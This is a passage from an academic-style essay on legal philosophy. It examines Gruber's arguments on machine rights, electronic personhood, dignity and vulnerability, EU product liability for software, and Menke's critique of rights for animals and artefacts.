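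Maatz (2025), in *Deanthropocentric Legal Subjectivity*, treats machines as actors for only one step in deciding who is liable for an accident. If an artificially intelligent machine injures someone, courts would attribute the harmful act to the machine and ask whether its behaviour broke the applicable rules of conduct. If it did, the operator or owner would be liable, and the machine would pay nothing. The victim would not have to find a careless human.

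Most of the article is about protecting people. In 1993 the Federal Court of Justice awarded a man 25,000 marks because his frozen sperm had been destroyed. It counted this as bodily injury, since the sperm still formed a "functional unit" with his body. In 2008 the Federal Constitutional Court recognised a right to the confidentiality and integrity of one's computer systems, because they hold so much of a user's personality. Maatz draws on both decisions to argue that breaking into such a system could, in some cases, entitle the user to compensation for more than financial loss.

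"Halzband" also extended a person into a technical system, but this only made the person liable. Maatz uses such an extension to give the person more protection, and says explicitly that the discussion does not advocate personifying information technology systems. A phone would matter because of its user and would have no claim of its own.

### Electronic persons and liability law in late 2026

In 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most advanced robots the status of "electronic person". But in its 2020 draft on AI liability, Parliament started from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality. According to Mayrhofer, the German Jurists' Conference, a large association of lawyers that debates law reform, also rejected the idea in 2022.

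The EU has instead changed its product liability rules. The Product Liability Directive of 2024 expressly includes software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Mayrhofer had argued that software was already a product under the older German statute, even when sold without a physical medium. Under the directive, courts can order manufacturers to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect, or its causal link to the harm, where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that the defect or link is likely. These rules ease the problem of proof that worried Gruber in 2013. Manufacturers can still generally plead that a defect was undiscoverable, although member states may restrict that defence.

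The Commission has given up its separate proposal for a directive on AI liability, so national law still largely governs the liability of users. In Germany, users are generally liable only if they were at fault. Car keepers are an important exception, because they are strictly liable even when the car drives itself. Germany has no general strict liability for robots of the kind Gruber drafted.

Product liability would not help the café owner. It covers death, injury, damaged property and, under the new directive, lost data, but not the price of unwanted coffee. Her case still falls under contract law, which treats the program's order as her own.

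## Why Gruber reserves full protection for living beings

In the last part of his essay on electronic commerce, Gruber separates the power to make binding declarations from the protection of a being for its own sake. This protection is the more demanding of the two elements he takes from Ehrlich. In Gruber's view, a program can have the power without the protection. Even if it could bind the café owner to a coffee order, it would have no dignity, so nobody would wrong it by deleting it. It would not hold basic rights even if it behaved as intelligently as a human being.

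German constitutional law extends some basic rights beyond living beings. Under Article 19(3) of the Basic Law, companies hold basic rights as far as the nature of the right allows, so the state cannot simply seize a company's warehouse. The usual explanation is that this protects the people behind the company. A program with its own assets would also have people behind it, and they might one day claim the same protection for its money. Gruber's restriction to living beings is therefore too broad if it covers every basic right, but it is much more convincing for dignity and for rights like bodily integrity, which no company has.

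### What an artificial being would need

Gruber does not entirely rule out dignity for artificial beings. They could have something like personal worth if human society accepted them as members, which would require them to be socially close to humans. He refers to the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who in 1962 contrasted the attitude people take when they resent or thank someone as a person with the attitude they take when they merely manage or repair a thing that gives them trouble.

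People could take the personal attitude towards an artificial being only if it acted intelligently and they could perceive it as similar to themselves. It would need a mental and a bodily identity. Like a living creature, it would have to strive for recognition, or at least for attention. It would also need some social competence and the capacity for mutual understanding. According to Gruber, it could expect compassion, care and legal protection of its dignity only if it met these conditions.

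Gruber cites the 2006 book (pp. 119 ff.) for the condition about social competence and mutual understanding. The wider idea of social closeness also resembles the book's preference for apes and pets, as Stucki reports it. So the book contributes mainly to the limit on machines here.

Gruber describes acceptance into society as a moral and legal birth. A being gradually develops into a member of society and acquires legal personality at the end. This account fits a robot better than a baby, which has full legal capacity from birth under § 1 of the Civil Code, although it understands nobody and has barely begun to develop socially. The book's idea of solidarity with one's own species would explain the difference, but then only nonhumans would have to meet the conditions for membership.

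In 2013 Gruber thought robotics was not heading towards such beings. In his article on strict liability, he counted humanoid robots with "machine rights" among the common fantasies about the future. He wrote that real robots depended on networks and people and were built for particular settings, such as operating theatres or road traffic. A machine that works only as part of a network hardly has the separate identity he requires. Still, he took machine rights seriously enough to write a sixteen-page essay in 2014, "Was spricht gegen Maschinenrechte?" ("What speaks against machine rights?"), for a volume on autonomous machines.

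### Thinking and a living body

Gruber requires a body because of his view of thinking. He rejects the theory, which he associates with Hilary Putnam's early work, that the mind is a kind of software that could in principle run on any suitable hardware. He writes that thinking is conceivable only on the basis of the "wetware" of a living body.

Gruber argues in part that a thinking being's thoughts are authentic because they have acquired their meaning over its own life, through bodily experience, whereas someone else has put a programmed being's thoughts into it.

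Gruber takes the rest of his argument from neuroscience. The brain's motor system, which controls movement, also helps people locate objects around them and recognise what others are doing. For instance, some of the same nerve cells are active when a monkey grasps a nut and when it watches somebody else grasp one. Gruber concludes that only beings with human or at least living bodies can follow another's actions as though they were their own, and so share a world of action with others.

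The contrast with programmed thoughts was stronger in 2012 than it is now, because language models acquire their abilities by training on huge amounts of text rather than from answers engineers write line by line. Gruber could still reply that text is not bodily experience. That reply would not work against a robot that had learned to walk and grasp by trial and error, since it would have a bodily history of its own without being alive. The neuroscience describes how humans and monkeys recognise actions, but it does not establish whether a body must be alive to do so.

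It is also unclear why thinking should matter so much for dignity. The 2006 book made having interests the minimum condition for rights, and a hen has an interest in being free of pain whether or not it thinks. If an animal that thinks little can deserve protection, a machine's inability to think is not enough reason to exclude it. An inability to feel would be a better reason. Gruber may well believe that only living bodies can feel, but his argument here is about thinking and empathy.

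### Being alive and seeming alive

After making the case for a living body, Gruber concedes that in the distant future people might come to regard a more or less humanoid robot as a living being, and even as human-like, despite its artificial origin. They would do so because they could empathise with its actions and saw in it experiences, feelings and vulnerabilities like their own. Apparently, it would be enough that people felt "connected, related, and close to it", as he does not add that the robot must really have what they see in it.

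Gruber's position involves a dispute in animal and robot ethics that Schröder, in *Robots and Rights*, describes using Mark Coeckelbergh's contrast between an "ontological stance" and a more recent "relational turn". On the ontological view, a being's status depends on its properties, such as whether it can suffer, while on the relational view it depends on how humans and that being live together. Gruber's argument about thinking and living bodies is ontological, but his concession about the robot is relational.

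One can reconcile them by reading the living-body argument as a prediction that people will in practice feel close only to things with bodies like theirs. This fits a theory in which legal subjects exist through attribution, but it makes protection depend on sympathy, which is a poor guide. Some people already treat bodiless chatbots as friends or partners, while few feel close to a carp. A manufacturer could also give a robot large eyes and a frightened voice, and people would then be more likely to grant it dignity than a fish that really suffers.

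The other way is to require that a being actually be alive, or at least able to feel, before it can have dignity. An earlier passage in the essay gives this some support, since Gruber writes that protection has a special relation to human beings both as social beings and as "extra-social, living individuals". If something about the individual lies outside society, other people's attributions cannot be the whole basis of its dignity. The humanoid robot would then qualify only if people were right to think it alive or able to feel, a condition the essay does not contain.

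Attribution can explain how a being gets a legal status without settling which beings ought to get one. Gruber comes close to this distinction when he says that even the "completion of birth" in § 1 requires a normative decision about who belongs to humankind. Such a decision can be good or bad, and a legislature could base it on whether a robot feels anything rather than on how appealing people find it. Reserving full protection for living beings is therefore compatible with his theory, but it needs a separate argument about life or feeling.

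### Vulnerability and one-sided care

Gruber's *Warum Nicht-Menschenrechte?* opens with unprotected refugees at sea, at borders and in camps. They have every human property anyone could require, yet human rights mostly protect people who already belong to a state. Gruber writes that even Arendt's "right to have rights" rests on attributions that humans make and that do not extend to all humans. This is a serious problem for any theory that makes protection depend on how others see a being.

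Gruber then repeats that, for the foreseeable future, only living beings can be considered for the full status of a legal person, which excludes machines. He gives no argument for this here. His reasons appear later in the essay, where he discusses animals and whole habitats, which cannot fight for recognition and have no voice in existing legal procedures.

Gruber suggests that rights need not depend on mutual recognition. They can also arise from one-sided care, and the reason for them is then the vulnerability of living beings. He takes up a remark quoted by the legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch, that the law's mortal sin is to believe one can deal with a human being without love. If the law can correct that error, Gruber sees nothing to stop it from extending care to non-humans. He ends the essay by hoping that human dignity will become the "dignity of the living".

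In the earlier essay, a being had to strive for recognition and be capable of mutual understanding. Gruber almost reverses these conditions here, because he is concerned with beings that can do neither.

The change is large for animals. A dog would do well under the earlier conditions because it seeks attention, reads human gestures and lives in a household, while a carp would fail most of them. On the later view, the carp has as good a claim as the dog because it can be injured just as badly. This removes much of the bias towards pets that Stucki criticised in the book.

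A peat bog meets none of the earlier conditions. It has no mind and wants nothing from anyone, so it would also fail the book's requirement of interests. In the 2016 essay, Gruber nevertheless expressly proposes to treat biotopes as "quasi-subjects", Latour's term for things that are neither purely natural individuals nor mere social constructions. His interest in habitats goes back at least to 2007, when the subtitle of his article on the rights of the living referred to natural communities of life. But vulnerability is harder to apply to a bog than to a carp. Drainage destroys a bog and kills the frogs in it, and one could say that only the frogs are vulnerable. To give the bog a claim of its own, Gruber would need to explain how a whole habitat can be harmed, and the essay does not do this.

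Under the earlier conditions, a program could in theory gain protection by acquiring a body and a place among humans. The later essay reserves full protection for living beings. Someone can delete or corrupt a program, but it is not vulnerable in the way a living being is. Gruber includes associations of humans and things among his possible new subjects, so software could be part of a protected association, much as the eBay account became part of its holder.

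Vulnerability is a better basis for the limit than likeness to humans, because it concerns what can happen to the being itself. However, Gruber ties vulnerability to life, and some living things, such as bacteria, almost certainly feel nothing. If engineers built a machine that could suffer, it would be hard to explain why its suffering counted for less because it was not alive. The phrase "for the foreseeable future" leaves room for that case, but Gruber does not say what would have to change.

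### Menke's objection

The objection that animals and artefacts can only receive rights, not demand them, comes from Menke's account of the history of emancipation. When workers and women demanded rights, they could not simply ask for the existing ones, because those were reserved for people considered independent. Their exclusion followed from the legal idea of a subject, so they had to change that idea. Social rights, for example, came from seeing people as shaped by the society they live in. Rights for animals and artefacts look like the next step in this series.

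Menke thinks this series does not extend to Gruber's quasi-subjects. Earlier holders of rights were also political actors, because fighting for their own rights made them think about rights in general. A person who demands something as a right demands it for everyone in the same position. Quasi-subjects cannot be political actors, and Menke credits Gruber with openly accepting this when he derives their rights from one-sided care.

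But Menke draws a consequence that Gruber does not. If some beings can only receive rights, somebody else must grant and maintain those rights, and that is a form of rule. He refers to Hegel, who held that a condition in which rights are merely granted presupposes a sovereign as "lord of the world". A hen with rights would still be governed by humans and have no say in how.

That is true, but the hen already lives under human government, and duties of animal protection are just as one-sided. Menke's point is an objection to expecting rights to free animals from human power, but it gives no reason to prefer the present law.

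Menke does not want to return to the older idea of rights either, because he finds a paradox in it. Political struggle produces rights that then limit later politics. Once people have won a right, it protects whatever they happen to want, and they no longer have to justify this to anyone. For example, an owner who has the right to leave a house empty can do so during a housing shortage.

His last argument is about equality. Like Gruber, he wants to use law against domination throughout society, including in private relations, and he takes this to mean securing equal participation for everyone. He grants that animals, machines and even substances are parts of social practices and can matter there as more than tools. But they cannot reflect on their role in a practice and help to govern it, and he thinks that calling their position a right hides that difference.

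Menke then doubts that rights are the best means of equality even among humans. He argues that rights can only secure the possibility of not taking part. Freedom of religion, for instance, lets people stay away from a church but gives them no vote in how it is run. Equal power to participate would need a law that organises it directly, which he calls "law without rights".

A hen or an ape mostly needs to be left out of human purposes, so a right not to take part would suit it well. Menke says the only legitimate function of rights is to secure this possibility of not taking part, which makes his conclusion more favourable to animal rights than his opening suggests. A purchasing program, by contrast, has no use for such a right, since it exists to take part in trade and loses nothing by doing so. Giving it the power to make contracts may be useful, but doing so does not require the language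 of emancipation.

### After the exchange with Menke

Gruber returned to these questions in two book chapters. The 2018 volume *Gegenrechte* is largely a debate about Menke's critique of rights, and takes its title from his term for an alternative, "counter-rights". Gruber's chapter is about how enabling rights and counter-rights can be presented in civil proceedings. This matters for beings without a voice. A carp or a bog can affect a case only if the procedure lets somebody speak for it, and humans would still be in charge of a better procedure.

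Gruber's 2019 chapter, "Mensch oder Maschine" ("Human or machine"), goes back to a talk at a 2017 symposium. Funke and Schmolke (2019), in *Menschenbilder im Recht*, say that it sets out a decentred concept of the subject and a "de-anthropocentring" of law, a move away from treating the human being as law's centre. Gruber had used both ideas in the exchange with Menke, so he evidently continued to pursue them. He published an English version of the 2016 essay in 2020, and by 2025 he was using "de-anthropocentring" in the subtitle of an article with Maatz on private-law responsibility.
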